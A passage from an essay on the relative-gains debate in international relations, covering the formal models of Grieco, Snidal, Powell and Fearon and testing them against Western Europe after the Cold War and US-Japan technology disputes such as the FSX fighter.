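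The model implies that the end of a common threat can make former partners value their agreements less. While A, B and C all count as rivals, A values its agreement with B at 0.5. When C collapses, A can compare itself only with B, and the value falls to −2. Losing one state matters much less in a larger field, since going from ten states to nine lowers A's valuation only from 2.44 to about 2.38. Former partners should therefore worry about a fall towards two states. A contest over AI that only the United States and China could win would be close to the two-state case.

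Snidal's r is an assumption, like Grieco's k, and Powell's model offers a possible explanation for r. If B could never gain from war, A would have no security reason to compare its gains with B's, r would be zero, and the agreement would be worth 3 to A however many states there were. The number of rivals therefore matters only if states might use force or if a lead is useful in some other way. Two former allies could be the only great powers left and still trade freely, provided neither could gain by attacking or threatening the other.

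### Which rivals count

Two years later Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated both models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing what theorists gain from making different assumptions about preferences and constraints. Snidal offered a further proof that his main result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed. Powell and Snidal both presented their work as part of a theory that would draw on both realism and neoliberalism and pay attention to context.

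Context can undo the effect of numbers in the example above, which assumes that A worries about every other state equally. If A shares a border with B and the other eight states are an ocean away, B may account for nine-tenths of A's worry. At r = 1 the trade agreement is then worth 3 − 0.9 × 5, or −1.5, and A refuses it even in a world of ten states. A signs only if B accounts for less than 60 per cent of its worry. The number of rivals that A takes seriously therefore has to be large, and the total number of states doesn't measure that. Similarly, when the threat from C recedes, C can survive as a state and still drop out of A's calculations.

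Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, raised two further objections to Snidal's result. He argued that states compare percentage gains rather than absolute ones, and that in the modern world the number of states grows because existing states break up, as the Soviet Union did. With these assumptions, he found that concern for relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions even as the number of states rises.

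The two objections work together. Suppose A and B each have an output of 100, and a deal brings each of them 3, or 3 per cent. At r = 1 the deal is worth nothing to A. If B then splits into two states of 50 each and A makes the same deal with one of them, A still gains 3 per cent, but its partner gains 6 per cent. The other state gains nothing, so A's rivals gain an average of 3 per cent, and the deal is still worth nothing to A. On Snidal's count of absolute gains, adding a third state should have raised the deal's value to 1.5. If trade with a smaller partner brought each side only half as much, A would gain 1.5 per cent and its rivals an average of 1.5 per cent, so the deal would still be worth nothing to A.

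If the odds in war depend on the ratio of the two states' outputs, as they do in the example used for Powell's model, equal absolute gains favour the smaller side. When A's partner has half its output and each gains 3 from a deal, A's probability of winning a war between them falls from 80 per cent to about 79 per cent, although the partner remains much smaller. This supports Mosher's percentage measure, but it does not show that A should refuse the deal. Attacking would still leave the smaller state worse off, so by Powell's reasoning A has no cause for alarm unless it expects its partner to keep growing faster and overtake it.

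The effect of a common enemy's collapse may therefore depend on how it collapses. If C drops out of the contest, A and B have fewer rivals to compare themselves with, and each matters more to the other. If C breaks into several states that still count, the number of rivals goes up, but if Mosher is right, that alone is no reason to expect cooperation to become easier. He also used his model to predict the effects of states merging, with the European Union as his example. A merger reduces the number of rivals, which in Snidal's model would tend to make relative gains matter more to the states outside it, whereas Mosher's measure also accounts for the merged state's size.

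### Extortion and haggling

So far B has had to choose between war and peace, but it could also threaten war to get better terms. Suppose the cost of war is 3. If A has signed, B has 110 under peace and expects about 111.5 from attacking. B can therefore demand about 1.5 units a year to keep the peace, and A will agree because a war would leave it with about 93.5. There is no war, but A ends up with about 99.5, less than the 100 it had before it signed. If A foresees the demand, it will refuse the deal, even though neither side expects a war.

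Fearon argues that relative gains can block a profitable agreement only if two conditions hold. The first is that states cannot credibly promise not to use an advantage from the agreement to extract more later. This is a commitment problem, like cheating in the prisoner's dilemma, but tit-for-tat may not solve it. Retaliation works only if the victim can still hurt the offender, and here the agreement has weakened the victim.

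The second condition is that the states cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. In the example they could, if B handed A 1.5 units of output at the outset. A would then have 102.5 and B 108.5. The gap would shrink to 6, B would no longer gain by attacking at a cost of 3, and both states would be better off than without the deal. B would give up in advance the amount it could otherwise have extorted, and in return would get an agreement that A would otherwise refuse. But if B promised to hand over the units only after its output had reached 110, A would again be relying on the goodwill of a stronger neighbour.

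Fearon complains that realists had not explained when this second condition should hold. In the 1993 exchange, which Fearon cites, Grieco answered that states do sometimes receive unequal gains and that it is "implausible" to assume they will routinely bargain the problem away. The first half of this answer is true but does not help much, since a state that accepts an unequal gain has not refused the deal. The second half concedes Fearon's point that relative gains may prevent cooperation only when bargaining fails. Fearon allows one exception. Risk-averse states that do not know how the gains will turn out might prefer no agreement to any division they could write down today. That exception could matter a good deal for a technology whose value nobody can yet estimate.

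Sometimes states are dividing a source of power. Fearon examined this case in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997), using territory as his example. A state that gains land today may have a stronger army later, and can then ask for more. Compensating the other state in some other form may not restore the balance. If B takes a mountain pass and pays A in luxury goods, A becomes richer but is also easier to invade.

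Haggling can also stop an agreement between states that have nothing to fear from each other. In his 1998 model Fearon put two stages together. The states first hold out for the better of two possible deals, each waiting for the other to concede, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under whichever deal they have chosen. Let the agreement's benefits total 1 a year. Call the difference between the better and the worse deal for each state D, the two states' combined yearly loss from having no agreement N, and the yearly discount rate i. If both deals are enforceable and the dispute isn't settled at once, the expected delay is

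D / [i × (1 + N − D)]

When D and N are both 0.2, the expected delay is two years at a discount rate of 10 per cent. It rises to ten years at a rate of 2 per cent, which gives the future more weight.

The formula also suggests why rivals might take longer to agree after a common threat recedes, even if relative gains play no part. Suppose that while C is dangerous, A and B together lose 3 units a year without an agreement. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, they can expect to settle in about half a year. When C collapses and N falls to 0.2, the expected delay rises to two years. The delay grows because A and B have less reason to hurry, even though neither has begun to fear the other.

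The loss of a shared threat can also strain an existing agreement. In the second stage of Fearon's model, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce because the state with the smaller share has more to gain by reneging. But that state will accept worse terms if having no agreement would hurt it badly. Suppose that A receives 0.3 a year under a deal, could get 1.5 a year by cheating until B noticed, and discounts the future at 10 per cent. If the breakdown of the deal would cost A 1 a year, A will comply as long as B can detect cheating within about seven years. If C's collapse reduces that cost to 0.1 a year, B must be able to detect cheating within about three years, so inspections that were adequate before the collapse might not be adequate afterwards.

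Fearon applied the model to the arms race of the early Cold War. In the 1950s the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, and American governments said that no arms agreement would be safe without them. Matthew Evangelista, a historian of the negotiations, concluded that most American officials in any case preferred an unrestrained race to any agreement they could conceivably get. Those preferences would make the situation Deadlock, which a high k can produce. Fearon proposed a different reading. In June 1955 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up the bargaining power this gave it for little in return. Fearon took this to mean that Dulles thought the race costly and believed that the Soviets would have to give way first.

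Events after 1960 fit this reading fairly well. Satellites let each side count the other's missiles, which made verification much easier. The talks that produced the arms limitation agreements of 1972 were then largely about which weapons to count and who would accept which limits. But a state worried about relative strength would also refuse to accept a lower limit on missiles than its rival's. Fearon shows that the early refusals need not have come from a settled preference for arms racing. He does not separate the wish for a better bargain from the fear of what the rival would do if it got the better bargain, and in arms control the two may be impossible to separate.

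As Fearon himself points out, disputes over terms are also easier to find in the historical record than problems of enforcement. Governments that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have little reason to negotiate seriously, so scholars mostly study negotiations in which enforcement looked manageable and the quarrel was over terms. Concerns about relative gains may be hidden in the same way. If two states feared each other's growth so much that no division of the gains could reassure them, they might never open talks, and historians would have no refusal to find.

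Trade talks are a clearer example of holding out for better terms. In the Kennedy Round, which ended in 1967, the decisive concessions came just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. If fear of the partner's gains had been the obstacle, the deadline should not have removed it. Grieco took the European Community's resistance in the later Tokyo Round as evidence that states worry about relative gains, but some of that resistance may also have been holding out.

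### The charge that the debate was badly posed

Some scholars concluded from these models that the original dispute had been a mistake. In *War and the State* (2007), Wagner attacked what he saw as invalid arguments in the long debate about realism, and held that conflict between states belongs to a wider study of political order and organized violence. The teacher who wrote the earlier essay on absolute and relative gains also wrote an essay on Wagner's book, under the same title, *War and the State* (2025). It lists the dispute over gains among Wagner's examples of "approaches" that pass for theories. Scholars can use an approach to decide what to look for, but it yields no prediction that could turn out false, so they cannot use evidence to choose between approaches.

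Wagner's alternative, as the essay describes it, treats violence as part of bargaining. Fighting, or the prospect of it, changes what each side expects to get without an agreement, and so the terms it will accept. B's demand for 1.5 units a year is a small example. B's larger output matters to A because it improves what B could get without A's consent. On this view, a state does not have to choose between pursuing absolute and relative gains, because a relative loss now can lead to an absolute loss later.

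The criticism is fair to much of what the two sides wrote in the 1980s, but less fair to Snidal, whose result about the number of states holds for states that care about rank for any reason. Governments might care about rank for reasons other than war, such as prestige or an election decided by whether the country is falling behind. The critics have also struggled to offer an equally definite alternative. The 2025 essay praises the book but agrees with Fearon that Wagner is often clearer about what he opposes than about what he offers.

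Powell's approach also has a difficulty, because nobody can observe the cost of a war that has not happened. An analyst who sees former allies abandon an agreement and concludes that war between them must have become less costly is reasoning in a circle, as is one who concludes that k must have risen. But arsenals, geography, war plans and the opinions of generals all bear on the cost of force, and an analyst can examine them before finding out whether the agreement survived. An analyst can likewise judge the number of serious rivals by whom a state arms against and spies on. If an enemy disappears and neither kind of evidence changes, but cooperation still breaks down, the likelier causes are haggling and cheating.

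## Western Europe after the Soviet threat, 1990 to 1999

The Soviet Union gave up control of Eastern Europe in 1989 and broke apart in December 1991. Western Europe lost its common enemy but kept its alliance and its common market, which gave scholars the case that Grieco's study of the Tokyo Round codes had lacked. McLeod (1996), in *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline*, called the evolving European Union the great testing ground for neorealist and neoliberal ideas about cooperation. By then, a leading realist and a leading institutionalist had both published their predictions.

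### What each side predicted

In *Back to the Future*, the realist John Mearsheimer (1990) of the University of Chicago considered what would happen if the Cold War ended completely. In his scenario, Soviet forces would leave Eastern Europe, American and British forces would leave Germany, and NATO would survive at most on paper. He expected the following decades to be less violent than 1900 to 1945 but substantially more violent than the Cold War. In a shorter version for general readers, *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War* (1990), he wrote that social scientists' theories of war and peace were about to undergo a vast test, and that he was stating his own views openly.

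Mearsheimer thought that West European cooperation was largely a product of the Cold War. While the Soviet army threatened both France and West Germany, France had reason to welcome German growth, because a richer Germany helped deter an attack on either country. France could also expect a rational German government not to use its wealth against France, since Moscow would benefit from any quarrel between them. The United States, which Mearsheimer called a "night watchman", gave France further assurance. American troops in West Germany kept the Germans from attacking anyone, so France did not have to fear their rearmament. If the Soviet threat disappeared and the American troops left, he argued, West European states would again view one another with suspicion and worry about who was gaining more. He imagined a European Community that expanded east and made every member richer, but the Germans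 richest of all, and he expected this to deeply concern the French.

Liberals pointed to four decades in which members of the European Community had traded heavily and lived in peace. Mearsheimer replied that the Soviet threat could explain both the trade and the peace, and that Europe's economies had probably never been more interdependent than between 1890 and 1914, just before the First World War.

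To add his argument to Grieco's formula, let *s* be the part of each unit of B's gain that helps protect A from the common enemy. A then values the agreement at V − k(W − V) + sW. The table shows the result for the trade agreement that gives A 3 and B 5, with illustrative values of k and *s*.

| Situation | k | s | Value of the agreement to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common enemy and outside protector | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 |
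| Protector only | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 | −1 |

When the shared enemy is gone, state A no longer benefits from its rival B becoming stronger, so their agreement is worth half as much to A. A still signs because the protector keeps its fear of B low. A refuses only if the protector leaves too.

Keohane, the institutionalist, and Stanley Hoffmann, a colleague at Harvard, criticized Mearsheimer's article in letters to the journal that had published it. Mearsheimer replied in the same issue, in autumn 1990, with a more specific forecast that the end of the Cold War would probably weaken the Community. Keohane expected governments to keep using the institutions they had. In a 1993 chapter for a volume on the debate, edited by David Baldwin, he therefore predicted that the Community would be larger in 2000, and would affect its members' policies more, than when the Berlin Wall fell in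 November 1989.

If the Community had decayed, Keohane could still have said that his theory didn't apply because the members' interests no longer overlapped enough. He made that excuse harder to use by predicting a direction of change and giving a date.

### Maastricht, the euro and NATO

The twelve members of the Community agreed on the Maastricht Treaty in December 1991, the month the Soviet Union ended. The treaty came into force in November 1993 and created the European Union. It gave the European Parliament more power, committed the members to work towards a common foreign and security policy, and set a timetable for a single currency. Eleven countries adopted the euro on 1 January 1999, the last starting date the treaty allowed. They handed control of their interest rates to a European Central Bank and gave up the right to devalue against one another. Walter (2018) describes the monetary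 union's institutions as having powers far beyond those of existing international organizations.

| What Mearsheimer assumed or expected in 1990 | What had happened by the end of 1999 |
|---|---|
| Soviet forces leave Eastern Europe | The last Russian troops left Germany in 1994 |
| American forces leave the Continent | About 100,000 remained, roughly a third of the Cold War number |
| NATO dissolves or survives only on paper | NATO had fought in Bosnia and Kosovo and grown from 16 members to 19 |
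| Germany eventually seeks nuclear weapons | Germany renounced them again in the 1990 treaty on its unification |
| The Community grows weaker | It had grown from 12 members to 15, and 11 of them shared a currency |
| Civil war in Yugoslavia is a distinct possibility | Yugoslavia collapsed into war from 1991 |

In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) quoted Mearsheimer's forecasts about NATO and the Community and judged them wrong. They also criticized him for moving to the vaguer claim that institutions have minimal influence on what states do. Mearsheimer had explained NATO's role in the Cold War as a reflection of the division of power between two blocs. If the alliance had been nothing more than that, it should have ended when the Soviet bloc collapsed.

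The record was less smooth than the table makes it look, and some of the trouble fits the realist view. France and Britain both disliked the prospect of a united Germany. According to Wachtel's *Maastricht*, France welcomed the end of a dangerous Cold War frontier but feared a larger and more powerful neighbour. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, tried to slow unification down. In July 1990 one of her ministers, Nicholas Ridley, had to resign after telling a magazine that monetary union was a German scheme to take over Europe. Neither government expected a German attack soon, but both worried about their position relative to Germany just when realists said they would.

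The treaty nearly failed. Danish voters rejected it in June 1992, and French voters approved it that September by only about 51 per cent to 49. The Danes accepted it in May 1993, by 56.8 per cent to 43.2, after winning exemptions from the single currency and from cooperation on defence. The British Parliament ratified it two days later, also with an exemption from the single currency. Meanwhile Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had raised interest rates to contain the inflation that followed unification. Countries that had tied their currencies to the mark had to keep their own rates high during a recession. Britain and Italy abandoned the tie in September 1992, and in August 1993 the remaining members loosened the system so far that it hardly constrained them. Wachtel calls the new common foreign policy stillborn, because the members were so divided over the war in Yugoslavia.

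The currency crisis is weaker evidence for realism than the alarm over unification. Britain left the Exchange Rate Mechanism because high interest rates were hurting Britain, and it would have had the same reason to leave even if Germany had been suffering just as much. In early 1994 the economic spokesman of Germany's Social Democrats proposed postponing the monetary union by ten years. An observer at that point might well have concluded that the evidence favored Mearsheimer.

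### Grieco's binding argument

Several scholars argued that the Community's revival undercut neorealism. *The Maastricht Treaty, Economic and Monetary Union and the neo-realist research programme* (Grieco, 1995) responds to them. Grieco's earlier account implied that France would hesitate to deepen its ties with Germany, which was already stronger and had just gained 16 million people through reunification. France instead became one of the main advocates of monetary union.

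Grieco's solution was to add a hypothesis about institutions. He proposed that when states negotiate rules for pursuing a common interest, the weaker but still influential partners will seek rules that give them an effective voice, to keep the strongest partner from dominating them. Political scientists call this strategy binding, because the weaker states use an institution to constrain the stronger one.

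Monetary policy suited the argument well. Under the European Monetary System in the 1980s, the Bundesbank set interest rates for German conditions, and the other members had to follow to hold their currencies steady against the mark, so France had almost no say. In the European Central Bank, each member of the governing council had one vote on interest rates. In 1999 the council had 17 members, the governors of eleven national central banks and a six-person board, so the head of the Bundesbank had the same vote as the governor from Luxembourg. France could not match German economic power, but it could replace a system in which Germany decided alone with one in which Germany could be outvoted.

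Binding may also explain why most members preferred a full union to Britain's alternative, the "hard ECU", a common currency that would have circulated alongside the national ones. The hard ECU would have made some cross-border business easier, but it would have left the Bundesbank in control of the mark and so, in practice, of monetary policy in the countries that followed it.

Grieco asked readers to judge the revision by the standards of Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science. Lakatos held that scientists may add hypotheses to protect the core of a theory from awkward facts, but the additions must also make new predictions, some of which must come true. Otherwise the research programme is degenerating. Grieco's hypothesis does better on this test than an ad hoc excuse. Grieco points out that the realist Hans Morgenthau had described the Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s in much the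 same way, as a French attempt to limit and channel German power. The hypothesis also has testable implications. Middle-sized states should fight harder over voting rules than very small states with no hope of influence, and they should lose interest in an institution where the strongest member keeps a veto.

Britain is an awkward case for the argument that France joined the monetary union out of fear of Germany. Thatcher feared German power as much as Mitterrand did but, unlike him, thought a European currency would increase it. Britain had little say over German interest rates and could have gained some by joining, yet it stayed out. Fear of Germany therefore cannot explain either country's choice without some other factor, such as the two countries' economies or their ideas about sovereignty.

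A state that cared only about its own income would also have wanted the vote. Suppose an interest rate of 8 per cent suits German conditions and 5 per cent suits French conditions. Under the old system, France gets 8. If a joint bank settles on 6.5, France is better off, whatever happens to Germany. Keohane's egoists would accept that bargain as readily as Grieco's anxious states. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need a case in which a state accepted a worse economic result to gain a voice, or turned down a better one because it came without a voice.

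The hypothesis also fails to explain Germany's consent. If it were right, Germany should have kept the Bundesbank's control of European interest rates, which was a considerable asset. Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, may have given it up to reassure neighbours about unification. Germany also got much of what it wanted in return, since the new central bank was independent, sat in Frankfurt and had price stability as its main goal. Scholars still disagree about how much unification mattered. Van Mieghem (2014), a student thesis comparing the main accounts, found them split between writers who explain monetary union by national economic interests and writers who think it would not have happened without the prospect of a united Germany. The timing gives some support to the economic explanation, because a committee under Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, drew up the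 plan for monetary union in 1988 and 1989, before the Wall fell. The plan therefore did not originate with unification, though unification may have sped it up.

The most serious difficulty is with the idea of binding. An institution can bind a strong state only if that state will obey rules it dislikes. Featherstone, writing about the later euro crisis, describes a treaty like Maastricht as a device for creating enduring commitments, which is also how institutionalists see it. A neorealist who agrees with Mearsheimer that institutions have minimal influence cannot also hold that France made itself safer by joining one. Grieco therefore preserved neorealism as an account of what France wanted, but he did so by conceding much of his opponents' account of how institutions work. The danger Waltz had described was also military, and a vote on interest rates gave France no control over what Germany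 did with its income. So either the fear of German arms was already slight, or something other than the central bank was containing it.

### Which theories survive

Mearsheimer claimed that Europeans would fear one another's gains if they had neither an enemy nor a protector. The Soviet threat ended, but some American troops stayed, so the outcome does not refute his claim. In the terms of the earlier table, Western Europe moved from the top row to the middle one, where the agreement is worth less to A than before but A still signs. Mearsheimer had said in a footnote that an intermediate outcome, with some American and Soviet forces staying in place, was quite likely, and he advised the United States not to withdraw fully.

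The defence has limits, because he also wrote that the Soviet threat was the glue that held NATO together, and that without it the United States was likely to abandon the Continent. He thought the Germans would refuse to stay for long in an alliance that existed partly to watch them. Both predictions were wrong, since the United States and Germany stayed in NATO after the threat had gone. A theory that makes the alliance depend on the threat is therefore missing something about why alliances last.

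The 1990s are also evidence against the simplest shared-threat hypothesis, that cooperation ends soon after the common enemy does. Grieco's 1990 wording implied that k would rise once the Soviet threat had gone, yet the allies went on to build the most ambitious agreement in their history. Perhaps k rose but the agreement was valuable enough to outweigh the increase, or votes in the new institutions compensated for it. The alarm of 1989 and 1990 suggests that k did rise for a while, but whatever increase there was did not prevent the agreement.

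Powell's account fits this case well, because the end of the Soviet threat barely changed how much these states would lose by using force against one another. France and Britain had nuclear weapons, Germany had promised not to acquire them and to keep its forces below 370,000, and American troops still stood between them. No plausible German lead in income could have made an attack on France worthwhile, so France could safely let Germany gain more. This explains why cooperation was safe, but explaining why the members chose to deepen it also requires an account of what they wanted from the single currency.

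Keohane's prediction was right about both size and influence. Keohane and Martin saw the money and prestige that governments put into NATO and the Union as a sign that institutions matter. They argued that institutions can reduce fears about unequal gains by revealing who gets what, for example by publishing allies' military spending. But a correct forecast is weak evidence for the reasoning behind it when other reasoning leads to the same forecast. Van Evera, in *Primed for Peace*, also expected a peaceful Europe, mainly because of nuclear weapons and changes inside European societies that had removed the old causes of war. The democratic peace, the observation that democracies very rarely fight one another, predicts the same thing. Western Europe in the 1990s had strong institutions, nuclear deterrence, democratic governments and an American guarantee all at once, so this case alone cannot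 show which one kept the fear of relative gains low.

The United States did not withdraw from Western Europe in the 1990s. A withdrawal would have distinguished between some of these explanations, because it would have removed the American security guarantee but left the institutions and democracies in place. The United States had no protector to reassure it about its allies' gains, and as the Soviet threat receded, many Americans began to worry about Japan's gains.

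## The United States and Japan as the Cold War ended, 1987 to 1996

Japan had been an American ally against the Soviet Union since the early 1950s, and American forces protected it. By the 1980s its firms were also beating American ones in cars, machine tools and electronics, and from 1985 the United States ran a trade deficit with Japan of around $50 billion a year. Frey (2025) recalls in *How America outcompeted Japan* that Silicon Valley seemed to be in decline after American producers left the market for memory chips. Mastanduno (1998) reports in *Economics and Security in Statecraft and Scholarship* that most Americans in 1989 thought Japan's rising economic power threatened their security more than Soviet military power did.

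This case is a closer test of the shared-threat hypothesis than France and Germany, because the United States had no protector of its own. If the hypothesis is right, American officials should have begun in the late 1980s to object to arrangements they had long accepted for the sake of the alliance.

However, the Soviet threat was receding while Japan was catching up, so either change could explain American alarm about Japan. Grieco had argued that k, a state's sensitivity to its partner's larger gain, is higher when the state's own relative power is declining. That would be true even if the Soviet threat had not receded.

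### Three quarrels over technology

The American political scientist Michael Mastanduno examined the alarm at its height in his 1991 article *Do Relative Gains Matter?* He hypothesized that a dominant state will pursue relative gains against its allies more forcefully as its economic lead shrinks and the outside threat diminishes. He tested this on three disputes with Japan, over the FSX fighter aircraft, commercial satellites and high-definition television. All three industries used advanced technology with military and commercial value, and the Japanese government was helping its firms in each, so a concern with relative gains should have been easy to find.

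| Dispute | Who in Washington raised Japan's gains | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| FSX fighter | The Commerce Department, the trade representative and many members of Congress | Reopened a signed agreement in 1989 and obtained tighter terms |
| Commercial satellites | The trade representative, with support in Congress | Threatened trade sanctions, and Japan opened its government purchasing in 1990 |
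| High-definition television | The commerce secretary, members of Congress and some Pentagon officials | Refused to finance an American industry |

American companies led the world in satellites, but Japanese government bodies would not buy foreign ones if doing so might hold back Japan's own programme. In May 1989 the US trade representative cited this policy under Super 301, a provision of the 1988 trade act that required Washington to identify unfair foreign practices and threaten retaliation. A year later Japan agreed to open its purchases to foreign bidders, except for satellites meant for research and development.

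Japan's public broadcaster had spent years developing high-definition television, and American electronics firms feared that whoever made the new sets would also dominate the chips and displays inside them. In 1989 their trade association asked for about $1.35 billion in federal grants, loans and guarantees. Robert Mosbacher, the commerce secretary, was sympathetic at first, but President Bush's economic advisers opposed picking industries to support, and Mosbacher gave way.

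Mastanduno found that officials worried about relative gains in all three disputes, but the worry shaped policy only over the fighter and the satellites, not television. He explained the difference by American officials' free-market beliefs and the powers of the agencies involved. Officials who believed in free trade could demand that Japan open its satellite market, and the government could change the terms of the fighter agreement, which needed its approval anyway. Subsidizing television makers would have required an industrial policy that the White House rejected on principle. International pressure can thus explain why officials of a declining power start to worry about a rival's gains, but not whether that worry shapes policy.

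The three cases also differ in how much they show about motives. An American government that cared only about its own income would have wanted to sell satellites to Japan, so the satellite dispute fits either theory. Television would have been better evidence, because the government would have had to spend money to stop a rival from getting ahead, but it declined to do so. The feared Japanese lead then disappeared when American firms developed digital systems in the early 1990s that made Japan's analogue system obsolete.

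### The FSX agreement

The FSX was to replace an older Japanese fighter, and Japan's defence engineers wanted to design it themselves. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell 1995), a history written for RAND, dates the American effort to stop them to the summer of 1985. The Pentagon wanted an aircraft compatible with American ones and did not want Japan to waste scarce defence money. It also hoped to prevent an independent Japanese arms industry from growing, which might lead to a more independent security policy. So the American officials most committed to the alliance were already guarding their country's position relative to Japan four years before the Berlin Wall fell.

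Japan gave in during 1987. Congress was then furious that a subsidiary of Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it make quieter submarines, and Lorell treats this scandal, along with friction over trade, as what doomed an all-Japanese design. The two governments agreed to develop a modified version of the F-16, a fighter made by the American company General Dynamics, and signed a memorandum in November 1988. Its main terms were these:

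- Japan would pay the whole cost of development, then estimated at about $1.2 billion.
- American firms would do 35 to 45 per cent of the development work.
- General Dynamics would give Japanese industry the technical data on the F-16.
- The United States would receive, free of charge, any improvements that Japan derived from the American data, which negotiators called "flowback".
- The United States could also buy technology that Japan had developed independently.

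Under the last two terms, it mattered which technology was derived and which was Japanese, and the two sides argued over this for years. They eventually treated four electronic systems as Japanese: the radar, the mission computer, the electronic warfare equipment and a navigation unit.

The State and Defense Departments had negotiated the agreement without the economic agencies. When it reached Congress in early 1989, critics called it a giveaway of aerospace technology to America's toughest economic rival. They feared that Japan would use the F-16 data to build airliners, and many thought Japan should buy F-16s instead, which would have reduced the trade deficit. The Commerce Department supported the critics within the government, and the new Bush administration asked Japan for what it called clarifications. Japan agreed that American firms would get about 40 per cent of the production work,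 a share the memorandum had left open, and gave firmer guarantees of American access to its technology. The United States would withhold the most sensitive software in the F-16's flight controls.

In May the Senate voted 52 to 47 against blocking the deal. Congress then passed a resolution sponsored by Senator Robert Byrd that set stricter conditions. Bush vetoed it, and in September the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

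Development of the FSX did not begin until April 1990, and it did not go as either group of Americans had hoped. The United States withheld the flight-control software, so Japanese engineers wrote their own. They also designed a new wing. Lorell concludes that the FSX became a virtually new Japanese fighter, only broadly based on the F-16. The critics had feared that the project would help Japan build an airliner industry. Lorell concludes that it would do little for that but would greatly increase Japan's ability to develop weapons, which the Pentagon had set out to prevent. The Americans did receive Japan's method of making wings from composite materials and access to its radar. In 1996 the two governments agreed on production, with about 40 per cent of the work going to American firms.

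Lorell blames this result partly on the lack of a single American policy. The Pentagon wanted to share F-16 data so that Japan would have no reason to develop its own technology, but the Commerce Department and Congress wanted to restrict the data, which encouraged Japan to develop its own. He also thinks the Americans badly overestimated the commercial value of the F-16 data to Japan and underestimated what Japanese military engineers could already do.

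The critics also seem to have compared the agreement with the wrong alternative, a Japanese purchase of finished F-16s. Joint development gave Japan a great deal more than that purchase would have, but Japan had planned to build its own fighter. The agreement therefore gave American firms work and technology they would not otherwise have had. Lieshout's rule that a state should measure gains from what it can expect without a deal would have favoured the original agreement. The dispute also illustrates what Grieco called the politics of metrics, because Commerce judged the agreement by its effect on airliners while the Pentagon looked at weapons.

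The FSX is still the best of the three cases as evidence that Americans cared about relative gains. General Dynamics stood to profit from the agreement as signed, and Japan was paying for everything, yet nearly half the Senate was ready to block it. The demand for 40 per cent of production is weaker evidence, since anyone bargaining for income would ask for that. Withholding the software is stronger evidence, because it earned the United States nothing and made sense only if Japan's progress was itself a danger. Even so, some of those who feared Japanese airliners were presumably worried that American manufacturers would lose sales, which is an absolute loss.

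### Japan's ally and its likeliest challenger

In *Mercantile Realism and Japanese Foreign Policy*, a 1996 working paper, Heginbotham and Samuels found that Japan worried more about the gains of the United States, its ally, than about those of China. This is the opposite of what we would expect if allies mind each other's gains less than enemies do. They tested Japan's conduct against structural realism (Waltz's neorealism), which they read as predicting that a state will be highly sensitive to the economic gains of countries it regards as military threats.

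China was the most likely threat to Japan after the Cold War. It had tested nuclear weapons, disputed Japan's ownership of the Senkaku islands, and increased its fleet of large surface warships from 36 in 1984 to 56 in 1993, while Japan's went from 63 to 62. Yet Japan helped China grow. It argued for lifting the sanctions that followed the killing of demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and it became China's largest supplier of aid. In December 1994 it announced that it would increase this aid by more than 40 per cent over the three years after 1996. When China tested a nuclear weapon in May 1995, Japan suspended planned increases in its grants, but grants were only about a quarter of its aid, and it kept its loans of about $6 billion. Japan's defence plan for 1996 cut its tanks by a quarter and its large warships from 60 to 50.

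Japan was much warier of its friends. Heginbotham and Samuels report that foreigners accounted for less than 0.1 per cent of investment in Japan between 1982 and 1992, under a tenth of the share in Germany, the next lowest of the seven large industrial democracies. West European countries faced the same barriers as the Americans, although they had no serious dispute with Japan and could hardly have attacked it.

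Mercantile realism is one explanation for this. Like other realist theories, it assumes that states compete for power and security, but it holds that a state may see technology and industry as the main sources of both. For such a state, losing its manufacturing or depending on foreigners for vital technology is the equivalent of being conquered. It will therefore worry most about rich countries that compete in the same advanced industries, however friendly and distant they are. The United States was such a country, whereas China bought Japanese machinery, sold Japan oil, and offered Japanese firms a market and a place to manufacture. Even so, a Japanese car executive advised against selling technology to the Chinese without securing the right to own factories in China, because they might otherwise use it to compete abroad.

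Mercantile realism also predicts that governments will care about who owns a firm, and the car parts dispute of 1995 supports this. The Clinton administration threatened 100 per cent tariffs on Japanese luxury cars unless Japan bought more American parts. Japanese reports suggested that buying them would have cut the cost of those parts by 20 to 30 per cent, but Japan refused numerical targets. It settled the dispute by agreeing to buy more parts from Japanese-owned factories in the United States, which gave Americans jobs but left the ownership and profits with the Japanese.

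Japan was willing to pay more for parts, whereas a government seeking only income would have bought the cheaper ones. The satellite case lacked this kind of evidence. But paying the higher price also protected Japanese jobs and long-standing ties between manufacturers and their suppliers, and voters and companies might have demanded that protection even if they had no theory of national power. Heginbotham and Samuels themselves attribute much of Japan's strategy to its institutions. After 1945 the military lost its political power, while the finance ministry and the trade ministry (MITI) kept theirs. Because their explanation depends so heavily on which ministries are strong, it is no longer mainly about anarchy.

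The findings on China damage Waltz's account more than Powell's. In Powell's model, a partner's gain is dangerous only if it could make force worthwhile. Heginbotham and Samuels grant that Japan could have defended its home islands against any neighbour for some time, even without American forces, but they argue that it also had interests farther away, such as in the South China Sea, which the United States had not promised to defend. Those interests make Japan's calm about China surprising, but less so than if Chinese growth had made an invasion of Japan feasible.

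The dates in their argument pose the biggest problem for the shared-threat hypothesis. Japan restricted American investment from 1950 onwards, when it depended completely on American protection. In 1966, during a dispute over whether Texas Instruments could open a business in Japan, officials warned that American pressure might harm the whole relationship. The authors conclude that the end of the Cold War was not a turning point for Japan's economic and technological position. If so, the Soviet threat had never persuaded Japan to welcome its ally's economic gains, and the end of that threat could not have made Japan less welcoming. Support for the hypothesis would then have to come from the American side of the relationship.

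### Lobbies, closed markets and the fear of decline

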